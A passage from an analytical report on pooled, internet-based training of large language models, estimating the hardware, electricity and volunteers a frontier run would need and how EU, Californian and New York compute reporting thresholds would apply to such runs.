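By the usual rule, Covenant-72B used about 88% of K2's training compute and 57% of LLaMA-2-70B's. Comparing their test results can't show whether training over the internet made the model worse, because the models learned from different text, and newer collections of web text tend to be better. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled and attribute most of the differences to data and training recipes. Data could explain Covenant-72B's higher scores on some tests as well as its lower scores on others.

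Covenant-72B trained on ordinary web text until the last 1.3% of training, when it switched to a selected mix that included instructions, code and maths. Its MMLU score then rose from 62.5 to 67.1. Before the switch, it was behind both datacentre models on this test, so its lead comes from the late change of data, not from pooled training.

Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, so a compute total can be misleading. Its MMLU score of 24.2 is no better than guessing, which would score about 25 because each question has four possible answers. The checkpoint may have been unfinished, or the data or training method may have been at fault. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's overall capability matches that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from about the same time with similar training compute. This is the nearest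 thing to evidence that a real pooled run had high statistical efficiency, but it is a single comparison based on scores the developers reported.

After the pooled run, Covenant AI separately trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens. It followed instructions much better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, scoring 64.7% on the IFEval test against their 45.5% and 40.7%. It also scored highest of the three on competition maths problems, at 26.3%. However, it scored lower than K2's chat version on grade-school maths, 63.9% to 79.0%, and was well behind on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Because this stage took place outside the pool, the scores mostly reflect Covenant AI's choice of fine-tuning data.

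Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B broadly competitive with centralised models of similar scale. That is a fair description of how it compares with LLaMA-2-70B and K2, but neither was a frontier model even when it was new. Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B appeared, and LLM360 published its report on K2 in January 2025. LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4e23 FLOP to train, a twenty-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out four months before LLaMA-2.

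## How many devices a frontier run needs and whether they can be gathered

Pluralis-8B gives the best available measure of what a small card contributes to pretraining over the internet. Its pool averaged 8.9e15 useful FLOP/s with about 100 cards online at a time, including the operator's own. Reaching 5e26 FLOP in 100 days takes 5.8e19 FLOP/s:

5.8e19 ÷ 8.9e15 ≈ 6,500 pools

6,500 pools × 100 cards = 650,000 cards

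Each card would have to deliver 8.9e13 useful FLOP/s, about a sixth of the estimated rate per H100 in Grok 4's training.

Most home computers would deliver less than the average, which Pluralis's own workstation cards raise. The contributed machines supplied roughly 1e22 FLOP over 34 days, or 5.7e13 FLOP/s each. At that speed, the frontier run needs a million cards.

Even the contributed machines were probably better than a typical gaming PC. Avraham and colleagues found that machines with the shortest network delays processed an average of 98 batches per minute, while those with the longest averaged 58. About half of the first group had an L40S, a datacentre card, while almost all of the second group had consumer cards. The measurements therefore can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the card, but a pool of ordinary home computers would have long delays and consumer cards,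 like the second group.

Two more adjustments are necessary. Replicas that train separately learn less from the same compute, and the penalty could be anywhere from 1 (no loss) to 6, Epoch AI's naive estimate for 10,000 replicas. Owners also switch their computers off. The number of cards is then:

cards = required FLOP/s × replica penalty ÷ (FLOP/s per card × share of time online)

| | Low | Middle | High |
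|---|---|---|---|
| Useful FLOP/s per card | 8.9e13 | 5.7e13 | 5.7e13 |
| Replica penalty | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Share of time online | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Cards training at any moment | 650,000 | 2.5 million | 6.1 million |
| Cards needed for 5e26 FLOP | 650,000 | 5.1 million | 18 million |
| Cards needed for 5e27 FLOP | 6.5 million | 51 million | 180 million |

The low case is close to a minimum for cards of this speed, because it assumes that nobody disconnects and that splitting the work adds no overhead. The number needed could exceed the high case. Experiments with 128 replicas of small models suggested penalties above 6. Under Pluralis-8B's rules, a card lent only at night would spend most of that time catching up, a problem the high case assumes a future system has solved.

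All three cases also assume that this many cards can train one model together. With batches the size of DeepSeek-V3's, only about 15,400 cards could work at once if every update waited until its whole batch was processed.

### Electricity and rent

Suppose a PC with a high-end card draws 500 watts while training and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Both are round assumptions. For the hardware, a rental price is available, since Song and colleagues put an RTX 5090 at $0.35 an hour. A 100-day run at the 5e26 yardstick would then require:

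| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 325 MW | 1.3 GW | 3 GW |
| Electricity used | 780 GWh | 3,000 GWh | 7,300 GWh |
| Cost of electricity | $117 million | $460 million | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of renting the cards instead | $550 million | $2.1 billion | $5.1 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. Even the low case uses 2.5 times as much electricity, and in the middle case the electricity alone costs nearly as much as Grok 4's entire training.

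Long (2024), who works at Pluralis, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that pools save money because homes need no special cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a datacentre's operating expenses. But the estimate for Grok 4 comes to 1.26 kilowatts per H100, well above the 0.7 kilowatts he gives for the chip alone, so it probably includes cooling. On these assumptions, the pool still uses more electricity because its cards do less useful work per watt.

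A single owner's electricity bill is modest. Training nonstop for 100 days uses 1,200 kWh and costs $180. Training eight hours a day over the same period costs $60.

### How many suitable cards exist

Manufacturers ship far more graphics cards than any of these cases requires. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counts cards sold separately or installed in desktop PCs. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market $8.8 billion in Q3’25*, reports shipments of 12.0 million for the third quarter of 2025, and GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report* gives 11.5 million for the fourth. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, reports 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 10% from the first, which implies about 11.4 million for the first. Shipments over the four quarters total roughly 47 million cards.

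These reports give only forecasts of the number of cards in use: 172 million for 2028, 152 million for 2029 and 193 million for 2030. The current number is probably of the same order of magnitude, since the firm doesn't expect rapid growth.

Few of these cards have the 24 GB of memory that Pluralis-8B required. The best evidence is Valve's monthly hardware survey of people who use Steam, its PC game store. In April 2026, 6.19% of surveyed users had at least 24 GB, according to TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026). In November, 24 GB cards were at 2.32%, down 3.08 percentage points in a month, according to ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026).

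The drop in 24 GB cards probably comes from a change in who answered the survey or in how Valve measured memory. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026) reports that Valve had already corrected one such error earlier in the year. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, takes the month's changes as a sign that new mainstream cards are spreading quickly, but that can't explain the drop, because more than half of all 24 GB cards would have had to disappear within weeks. The November figure may also leave out cards with more than 24 GB, but these are rare. *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (Lilly, 2025) puts the 32 GB RTX 5090 at 0.36% a year earlier.

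Taking 2.3% of the lowest forecast of cards in use and 6.2% of the highest gives 3.5 to 12 million cards with enough memory. The range is rough because Steam users also play on laptops and may own better cards than other people. It also includes AMD cards such as the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, but Pluralis admitted only five Nvidia models.

An owner also needs a good internet connection. Pluralis-8B's estimated peak traffic was two to three times what a typical home can upload, so probably fewer than half of homes have a fast enough connection. People who buy expensive cards may have faster connections than average, though. If a quarter to half of owners have an adequate connection, 0.9 to 6 million cards remain.

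The low case would need between 11% and 74% of those cards. The middle case would need 85% of them even with the highest supply figure, and the high case would need more cards than exist. For 5e27 FLOP, even the low case would require more cards than the supply.

Main memory requirements could reduce the supply further. According to ITHome's figures, 79% of surveyed machines have 16 or 32 GB, while Pluralis required 80 GB. Owners can add memory, but Lilly noted in late 2025 that its price was rising steeply.

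An operator could make the pipeline stages small enough to fit on 16 GB cards. These cards made up 23.5% of the survey in April and 17.1% in November, so including them would increase the number of cards with enough memory five- to eightfold. However, they are usually slower, and smaller stages lengthen the pipeline.

The whole stock of suitable cards would provide computing power comparable to that of a single large datacentre. At Pluralis-8B's average speed per card, all 3.5 to 12 million cards with at least 24 GB of memory would together match 0.6 to 1.9 million H100s running at Grok 4's rate. The Colossus 2 datacentre had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in August 2026.

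### Whether owners would lend their cards

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates protein movements, is the largest precedent. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43e18 FLOP/s without stating the number format. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives 1.2e18 FLOP/s at "full precision", which normally means 32 bits. The two figures may refer to different dates or ways of counting. According to Long, the peak was temporary. It came in March 2020, when people joined to support coronavirus research, and capacity was normally much lower.

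Epoch AI calculates that a pool running at the higher speed for 100 days would perform about 2e25 FLOP, or 4% of the yardstick. This estimate is generous because it treats a brief peak as a sustained speed and counts every operation as useful. But it is also based on 2020 hardware, so it may understate what a pool could do today.

Comparing the number of devices is fairer. Long counts over 2 million devices in Folding@home at its peak, of which 1.4 million were CPUs, so about 600,000 were presumably graphics cards. At the average speed per card in Pluralis-8B, 600,000 cards would perform 4.6e26 FLOP in 100 days. So volunteers have already lent almost as many cards as the low case requires.

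Their work was much easier to distribute than training, because Folding@home gave each computer its own piece, so a slow connection or a sudden departure affected nobody else. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, did the same and had over 5 million participants at its peak, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*. Gensyn builds infrastructure for decentralised training and has an interest in these precedents, but it concedes that volunteers bear all the costs, which limits how large such projects can grow.

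In Gensyn's account, the volunteer project closest to AI training is Leela Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Between 2017 and 2021, volunteers' computers ran more than ten million games of the program against itself. The games were independent of each other, so Leela Zero is a good precedent for generating reinforcement-learning data but a poor one for pretraining.

The most direct evidence is the demand to join Pluralis-8B, which was a tiny fraction of what a frontier run would need. Requests came from 612 internet addresses, fewer than one for every thousand cards in the low case. Of the 208 addresses admitted, 106 were admitted again later, a sign of commitment, and new ones kept appearing throughout the run. The limit of 60 places probably discouraged others, and a more ambitious model might attract more people. Still, an operator would have to attract a thousand times as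 much interest and sustain it for months.

### What payment could change

Long writes that voluntary contributions can't match centralised training, and proposes paying people instead. His main precedent is Bitcoin, which rewards people for running the machines that secure its network. He cites an estimate that these machines used about 150 TWh in 2022, an average of 17 gigawatts. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts, about a seventieth as much.

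Epoch AI measures the Bitcoin network by the value of its equipment. One mining company put the cost of its machines and sites at $30 million per exahash per second, a unit of mining speed. At that rate, the whole network, which ran at about 943 exahashes per second, would cost roughly $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this much money would buy a gigawatt-scale datacentre, enough for a training run of 3e27 FLOP, six times the yardstick.

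Buyers spent $8.8 billion on graphics cards in the third quarter of 2025, and a year's sales at that rate would exceed the value of all Bitcoin equipment. Bitcoin's achievement was to give owners a reason to keep their machines running. Mining pays as the work is done, anyone can check a result almost instantly, and the machines barely need to communicate, but pretraining has none of these advantages.

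Bitcoin is also a weak precedent for pooling home computers. Its miners bought specialised chips that can't train a model, and the estimate of their value includes $750,000 per megawatt for industrial sites. Ethereum, which Long also mentions, is a closer precedent because people mined it largely on graphics cards until 2022. But payment attracts whichever hardware does the work most cheaply, and Long expects market forces to push contributors towards cheaper hardware and locations. Participants in Covenant-72B received rewards, and each was expected to bring at least eight datacentre chips. A paid pool could therefore grow very large and contain few gaming PCs.

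An owner can also rent the card out. At $0.35 an hour, an RTX 5090 would bring in up to $840 in 100 days, or $660 after electricity. The owner would earn less in practice, because rental platforms take a share and the card may not always be rented. An owner who lends the card to a pool for free gives up that income and pays $180 for electricity.

If the operator matches the rental price, the low case costs $550 million, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. An operator with that much money could rent datacentre chips and avoid the replica penalty. Trying to rent 650,000 gaming cards at once would probably also drive up their price.

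Long's solution is to pay with a share of the model:

1. Contributors receive credentials in proportion to the computing they have done.
2. Anyone who wants to use the finished model needs credentials, which contributors can use themselves or transfer to others.
3. The model remains divided among the participants' machines, which answer requests together.

This only works if nobody can collect all the pieces. Someone with the complete model could run it more cheaply in a single datacentre, and the credentials would lose their value. Long therefore requires that extracting the model take more computing than training it from scratch.

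Pluralis-8B did not test this, because Pluralis ran copies of all seven stages and saved their weights every 500 steps, so it could have assembled the whole model. Avraham and colleagues cite separate work on preventing extraction. In their acknowledgements, they credit contributors with believing in the project. Even if the technique works at scale, contributors would have to pay for electricity months before anyone knows whether the model is worth using, whereas Bitcoin miners can sell what they earn as they go.

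### Epoch AI's growth forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI asked how long pooled training would take to catch up if past trends continued. The largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. The gap between them was about 1,000-fold. At these rates it shrinks by a factor of four each year:

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

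Epoch AI itself estimates that pooled runs would match frontier training compute in 2031, after five and a half years. It concludes that they won't do so this decade, and that even if they did, their models would still lag because pooled training is less efficient.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last that long. Using Folding@home and Bitcoin as guides, it estimates that the largest pools could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute if they also last longer. It says this leaves room for three to six more years of fast growth. At 20-fold a year, however, the room runs out sooner:

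log 50 ÷ log 20 ≈ 1.3 years

log 5,000 ÷ log 20 ≈ 2.8 years

Three to six years would fit growth of fourfold a year, which is the rate at which the gap between pooled and frontier runs closes. Epoch AI may have assumed that better hardware raises the limits over time, but it doesn't explain the step. If the limits are fixed, the forecast becomes more pessimistic. Pooled runs would reach about 3e27 FLOP in late 2028, and their rapid growth would end there. The frontier, growing fivefold a year, would by then be at about 9e28 FLOP.

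The runs that have finished since then fall short of the trend. The top of Epoch AI's range for the largest pooled runs is 6e23 FLOP, and 20-fold annual growth from there implies 2.7e24 by June 2026. Covenant-72B, which appeared in early 2026, used 4.8e23, and Pluralis-8B used far less. However, two runs are a small sample, and Pluralis limited the size of its pool on purpose. Records also tend to come in jumps, so a much larger run could bring growth back to the trend.

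Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished more than a year earlier, so compute grew less than eightfold a year between the two. Even if it grew eightfold every year while frontier compute grew fivefold, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take about 15 years.

Most of that growth must have come from faster chips, longer training or better use of the hardware, rather than from recruiting more hardware. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 participants with at least eight B200s each, or about 135 chips if nobody brought more. Growth of this kind doesn't help an operator gather 650,000 cards.

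### The optimists and the sceptics

Long argues that cost matters less than it seems. Users can easily switch to a better model, so the best one attracts most of the demand, and its income can pay for expensive training. If paying contributors can bring together more computing power than any company owns, as it did for Bitcoin, pools will eventually train the best models. Pools can start small, producing useful specialised models such as image generators for a particular field or voice-cloning tools, and grow from there.

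Avraham and colleagues add a technical reason for optimism. Larger models benefit from the square-cube law, and the signals they send may also be easier to compress. Pluralis-8B is 2.5 times as wide as a 1-billion-parameter test model but sends only about 51 values per token, compared with the smaller model's 40. Avraham and colleagues don't claim that this holds in general, since they have only two models to compare.

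Companies have caught up with much of the lead Long described, which is the best answer to his argument. He compared Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts with a quarter of a gigawatt of chips at Meta. Bitcoin's lead in power over a single gigawatt-scale datacentre is only 17-fold, and miners can't convert their machines to training. Long counts it as an advantage of pools that datacentres can join them, while home computers can't join a datacentre's run. That improves the odds that some pool reaches the frontier, but home computers then have to compete with datacentres for the same rewards.

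Sceptics have traditionally objected that slow connections would waste most of the computing power and that volunteers would never lend enough hardware. Pluralis-8B reached 63% of a datacentre cluster's efficiency, which largely answers the first objection, at least for a small pool. The second often relies on Folding@home's peak computing power, which was about a hundredth of what Meta planned to own in 2024. That comparison understates what volunteers could supply, because a similar number of today's cards could nearly reach the yardstick.

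But the yardstick dates from 2025. Frontier runs are growing, while Jon Peddie Research expects the number of graphics cards to fall by 2.5% a year until 2030. Gensyn, although it favours pooled training, extrapolates that frontier runs will reach about 2e29 FLOP by 2030, 400 times the yardstick. At today's speeds, the low case would then require 260 million cards, more than the 193 million graphics cards of all kinds that Peddie expects to be in use. Gensyn also expects Nvidia's new chips to be about ten times as fast as the H100 by the end of the decade. If gaming cards also become ten times as fast, the low case still requires 26 million of them, at least twice the number that have 24 GB of memory today.

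## What reporting thresholds count and when pooled runs would cross them

Several laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. These reporting thresholds are well below the compute used in the largest runs, so a pool could cross them without matching the frontier. The EU's main threshold is a fiftieth of the 5e26 yardstick, and California's is a fifth.

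### A model's total or a site's capacity

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act, give a lower number. Under them, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The number is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose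 even at 1e24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 1e23 can be. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave both numbers in April 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply.

California's SB 53, Chapter 138 of the state's 2025 statutes (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

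These thresholds all apply to the total compute behind one model. US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) also had a threshold for the capacity of a site. It required reports on computing clusters, meaning machines in a single datacentre, with a capacity above 1e20 operations per second and connections faster than 100 Gbit/s, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The rule is no longer in force because another order revoked 14110 on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

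For a datacentre, the two kinds of threshold are closely related. A cluster with a rated peak of 1e20 FLOP/s takes 39 days to perform 1e26 operations at 30% utilisation. A regulator who knows about the cluster therefore knows roughly what its owner could train.

The old order's cluster rule would not apply to a pool of home machines, however large. A pool that could reach the yardstick in 100 days at Pluralis-8B's efficiency would have a combined rated peak of about 2.6e20 FLOP/s, more than twice the order's capacity threshold. But the machines would be in hundreds of thousands of different places, on connections that typically upload at 60 Mbit/s, about 1,700 times slower than the order's threshold for connection speed. Each home would count as a separate site with one graphics card.

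A model's total is the same wherever the operations take place. The Commission's guidelines let a provider calculate it from the hardware:

training compute = number of devices × time in use × rated peak × utilisation

If the devices differ, the provider uses their average peak performance, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of devices changes during the run, the provider calculates compute for each period separately and adds up the results. These instructions cover a pool of mixed hardware with devices that constantly join and leave, though the Commission didn't write them with gaming PCs in mind. The provider can also estimate compute without hardware data, as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

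The Act also applies to providers anywhere in the world who put a model on the EU market. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. On a literal reading, one contributor in Brooklyn could be enough to meet that condition.

### Which operations count

A pool performs many operations whose results never reach the final model. Only the EU has detailed rules on which of these operations count toward a reporting threshold, and those rules were not written for pools.

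**Recomputed forward passes** don't count. Of the roughly eight operations per weight per token that Pluralis's software performs, the guidelines count only six.

**Separate replicas** count together toward a threshold. When a developer creates a model by averaging weights, the guidelines include the compute used to produce all of those weights, so an operator can't argue that a run with 1,000 replicas is 1,000 small training runs.

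**Generated training data** counts towards the 1e25 threshold unless it is publicly accessible. This includes data that the developer throws away. The Commission's example is a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, in which case the compute for all 100 counts. The attempts that a pool generates for reinforcement learning fit this description, and they can dominate the total. At two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it, the Commission's example comes to:

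generating 100 attempts: 100 × 2 = 200

training on 10 of them: 10 × 6 = 60

For attempts of equal length, the total is more than four times the compute for training alone. The 1e23 criterion, by contrast, includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, so the generated attempts in this example would not count towards it.

The exception for public data could matter to pools that share their results openly. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public material. That reason doesn't apply to an operator who publishes its own attempts, but the exception's wording doesn't exclude this case.

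**Rejected contributions** are the main gap in the guidelines. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted weight changes in each round, and the scoring system used changes from only 16.9 of them. The rejected changes never updated the model, which suggests that they don't count. But an operator that picks the best submissions is doing much the same as a developer who picks the best ten samples out of 100, which suggests that they do. Counting them would raise Covenant-72B's total by 44%, from 4.8e23 to about 6.9e23 FLOP, assuming that the published token count covers only accepted work. Both totals are far below the 1e25 threshold, but a difference of this size could decide whether a run near the threshold crosses it, since it is larger than the 30% error that the guidelines allow in an estimate.

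The American laws contain no such detail. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, counts integer and floating-point operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's wording is the same. Neither law excludes recomputation, so a strict reading would count all eight of the operations that Pluralis's software performs per weight per token. A pool using that software would then cross 1e26 when its total by the EU's method was 7.5e25.

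### Raw compute and the quality of the model

The Commission's hardware formula includes rated peak, time and utilisation but leaves out statistical efficiency, the fourth factor in effective compute. Time that a card spends waiting for data therefore doesn't count towards the threshold, but training counts in full even if it teaches the model little.

With Epoch AI's naive estimate of a sixfold penalty for 10,000 replicas, a pool that crosses the EU threshold has a model equivalent to a much smaller centralised run:

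1e25 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7e24 FLOP

With a penalty of about 6, a pooled run at the EU threshold would match a centralised run of about 1.7e24 FLOP, only about twice what Meta used for LLaMA-2-70B in 2023. At the Californian threshold, the same penalty would make a pooled run equivalent to a centralised run of 1.7e25 FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The penalty is uncertain, and it would be smaller for a pool with fewer replicas. If it were 2.5, a pooled run at the EU threshold would match a centralised run of 4e24 FLOP.

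Thresholds on raw compute therefore overstate a pooled model's capability. Counting effective compute would be fairer but hard to do, because nobody can measure a run's statistical efficiency without training a comparable model centrally. The Commission chose training compute partly because providers can estimate it easily from the number of parameters and the amount of data.

The EU has a procedure for models that cross the threshold without being especially capable. When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and its duties continue unless the Commission accepts the argument. Safety measures don't help, because the Commission considers what the model can do without them. The provider of a pooled model equivalent to a centralised run of 1.7e24 FLOP would have a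 strong case, since the Commission compares the model with the best ones available at the time. The Commission can also classify a model below 1e25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justify it. SB 53 gives developers no comparable way to contest the threshold.

### Where pooled runs stand

Covenant-72B is the only completed pooled run known to exceed the lowest threshold. Consilience 40B's computed total also exceeds it, but its training may not have been finished. No pooled run is close to the higher thresholds.

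| Run | Training compute | Compared with 1e23 | Compared with 1e25 | Compared with 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1e22 FLOP | 3 times below | 320 times below | 3,200 times below |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6e22 FLOP | 1.7 times below | 170 times below | 1,700 times below |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9e23 FLOP | 2.9 times above | 34 times below | 340 times below |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8e23 FLOP | 4.8 times above | 21 times below | 210 times below |

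Covenant-72B is already in the range where the Commission would normally consider a model general-purpose, but it was trained on datacentre servers. Pluralis-8B, the run with the most consumer cards, would have needed three times as much compute to reach 1e23 FLOP.

If the largest pooled runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's total in March 2026, as they did on average between 2020 and 2025 according to Epoch AI, the remaining time would be:

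1e25: log 21 ÷ log 20 ≈ 1.0 years

1e26: log 210 ÷ log 20 ≈ 1.8 years

This is an extrapolation, not a forecast of any planned run. Recent growth has been slower, at less than eightfold a year. The table also shows what would happen if pooled runs grew only fivefold a year, as frontier runs do.

| Growth per year | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP (yardstick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | March 2027 | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
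| Eightfold | Late summer 2027 | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Fivefold | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |

In all three cases, a pool crosses the EU threshold more than a year before it reaches the yardstick. Frontier training compute will have grown by then, so the gap between becoming subject to the law and catching up with the largest companies is even longer.

The hardware needed for 1e25 FLOP is also far more realistic than the hardware for a frontier run. At the average speed of the machines contributed to Pluralis-8B, a 100-day run would take:

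1e25 ÷ (5.7e13 FLOP/s × 8.64e6 s) ≈ 20,000 cards

The replica penalty doesn't affect this calculation, because the law counts operations whether or not they improve the model. Twenty thousand cards are at most 2 or 3% of those that have enough memory and a good enough connection. But they would all have to be online continuously, and Pluralis-8B had only about 60 contributed machines at a time. Reaching California's threshold would take 200,000 cards.

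A pool of datacentre servers would need far fewer participants than a pool of gaming PCs. Each participant in Covenant-72B supplied about 3.6e15 useful FLOP/s, so about 320 of them could reach the EU threshold of 1e25 operations in 100 days. That is 19 times the average number whose work the run used in each round. The first pooled run to cross the threshold will therefore probably use servers.

The thresholds could change before then. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 1e26, which would delay pooled runs from crossing it by roughly nine months if their compute grows 20-fold a year. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It must consider,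 among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

### Who has to report in the EU

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. When many parties develop a model together, the European Commission considers that the provider is usually the coordinator, but it can be the collaboration as a whole, depending on the circumstances.

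In the runs so far, it is fairly clear who the provider would be. Pluralis Research started the Pluralis-8B run, decided who could join and supplied machines for every stage, so it would be the provider if it released the model in the EU. Someone who lends a graphics card doesn't put anything on the market and would not normally have to report. The provider is difficult to identify only in a run without a coordinator, which Kryś and colleagues describe as a goal of the field. The collaboration might then be the provider, but it may have no office, legal representative or bank account.

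The provider has to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If it expects to exceed 1e25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Act assumes that developers can make this estimate because they reserve their hardware in advance. An operator that depends on volunteers can't reserve hardware, but it chooses the model's size and the amount of training text, which is enough for an estimate. The estimate could still be far off. The learning-rate schedule for Pluralis-8B allowed for 1.3 trillion tokens, but the run ended after 500 billion. An operator whose estimate is below the threshold has to track its compute and notify the Commission if the total later turns out to be above it.

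Releasing a model openly removes some of the provider's duties below 1e25, but none above it. The provider no longer has to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and it can't charge for access. Long's plan for paying contributors would fail both conditions, since users would need credentials and nobody could obtain the complete weights.

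A volunteer project might also argue that it isn't placing its model on the market, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Giving the model away doesn't settle the question, since the Act explicitly includes free supply. Hobbyists could make this argument more easily than a company such as Pluralis or Covenant AI.

Special rules apply to pools that start from someone else's model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. The operator becomes a provider only if it makes a significant change, which the Commission takes to mean using more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 5e24 FLOP, the limit would be about 1.7e24. If the operator can't find out or estimate the original figure, fixed limits apply:

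- 3.3e24 FLOP if the original model is classified as a systemic risk
- 3.3e22 FLOP if it isn't

The second limit is about as much compute as Pluralis-8B used in total, so a fairly small pool could become a provider if the original developer kept its training compute secret. The pool would have to document only its changes. If it passed the limit for a systemic-risk model, its modified version would also count as a systemic-risk model.

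### Who has to report in California and New York

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold of 1e26 operations. The operator of a pool fits the word "initiated" well. An individual contributor helps to train the model but uses only a tiny fraction of that compute, so probably isn't a frontier developer.

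New York uses the same definition and also defines "person" to include any non-governmental group of persons acting in concert, so a pool without a company behind it could count as a developer. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

Both states reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Pool operators probably earn far less. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital between them, including $7.6 million for Pluralis. Investment isn't revenue, but it gives an idea of the companies' size. New York's law, as first passed, defined large developers by compute, which could have included the operator of a big pool. According to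 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a later amendment replaced this with the revenue test.

| Duty above 1e26 operations | Developer with $500 million or less | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
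| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for a new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over the model that injures someone. A developer must report such an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

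The state laws do little to enforce the duties in the middle column. Both states can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, but only from large developers. An operator below the revenue line would break the law by not reporting an incident, though the acts' penalty provisions would not apply to it. The EU's threshold has no revenue condition, so a small operator that crosses 1e25 has the same notification, risk assessment and incident reporting duties as Google or OpenAI.

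## Whether pooled training makes the thresholds harder to enforce

A reporting threshold works only if developers report honestly or the authorities can tell when they don't. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold and the former US one both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The hardware makes a large run hard to hide, because a site with a hundred thousand chips is visible from its power use and heat, and very few companies can afford one.

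Compute governance, the attempt to oversee AI through the hardware it needs, relies on large runs continuing to need large, visible sites with few owners. Epoch AI warns that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier. If it caught up, home computers would be harder to find than datacentres, a pool might have no one the authorities could hold responsible or order to stop, and rules written for datacentre chips might not cover consumer cards. These problems are separate, since a run may be publicly known even if nobody controls it.

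### Seeing a run

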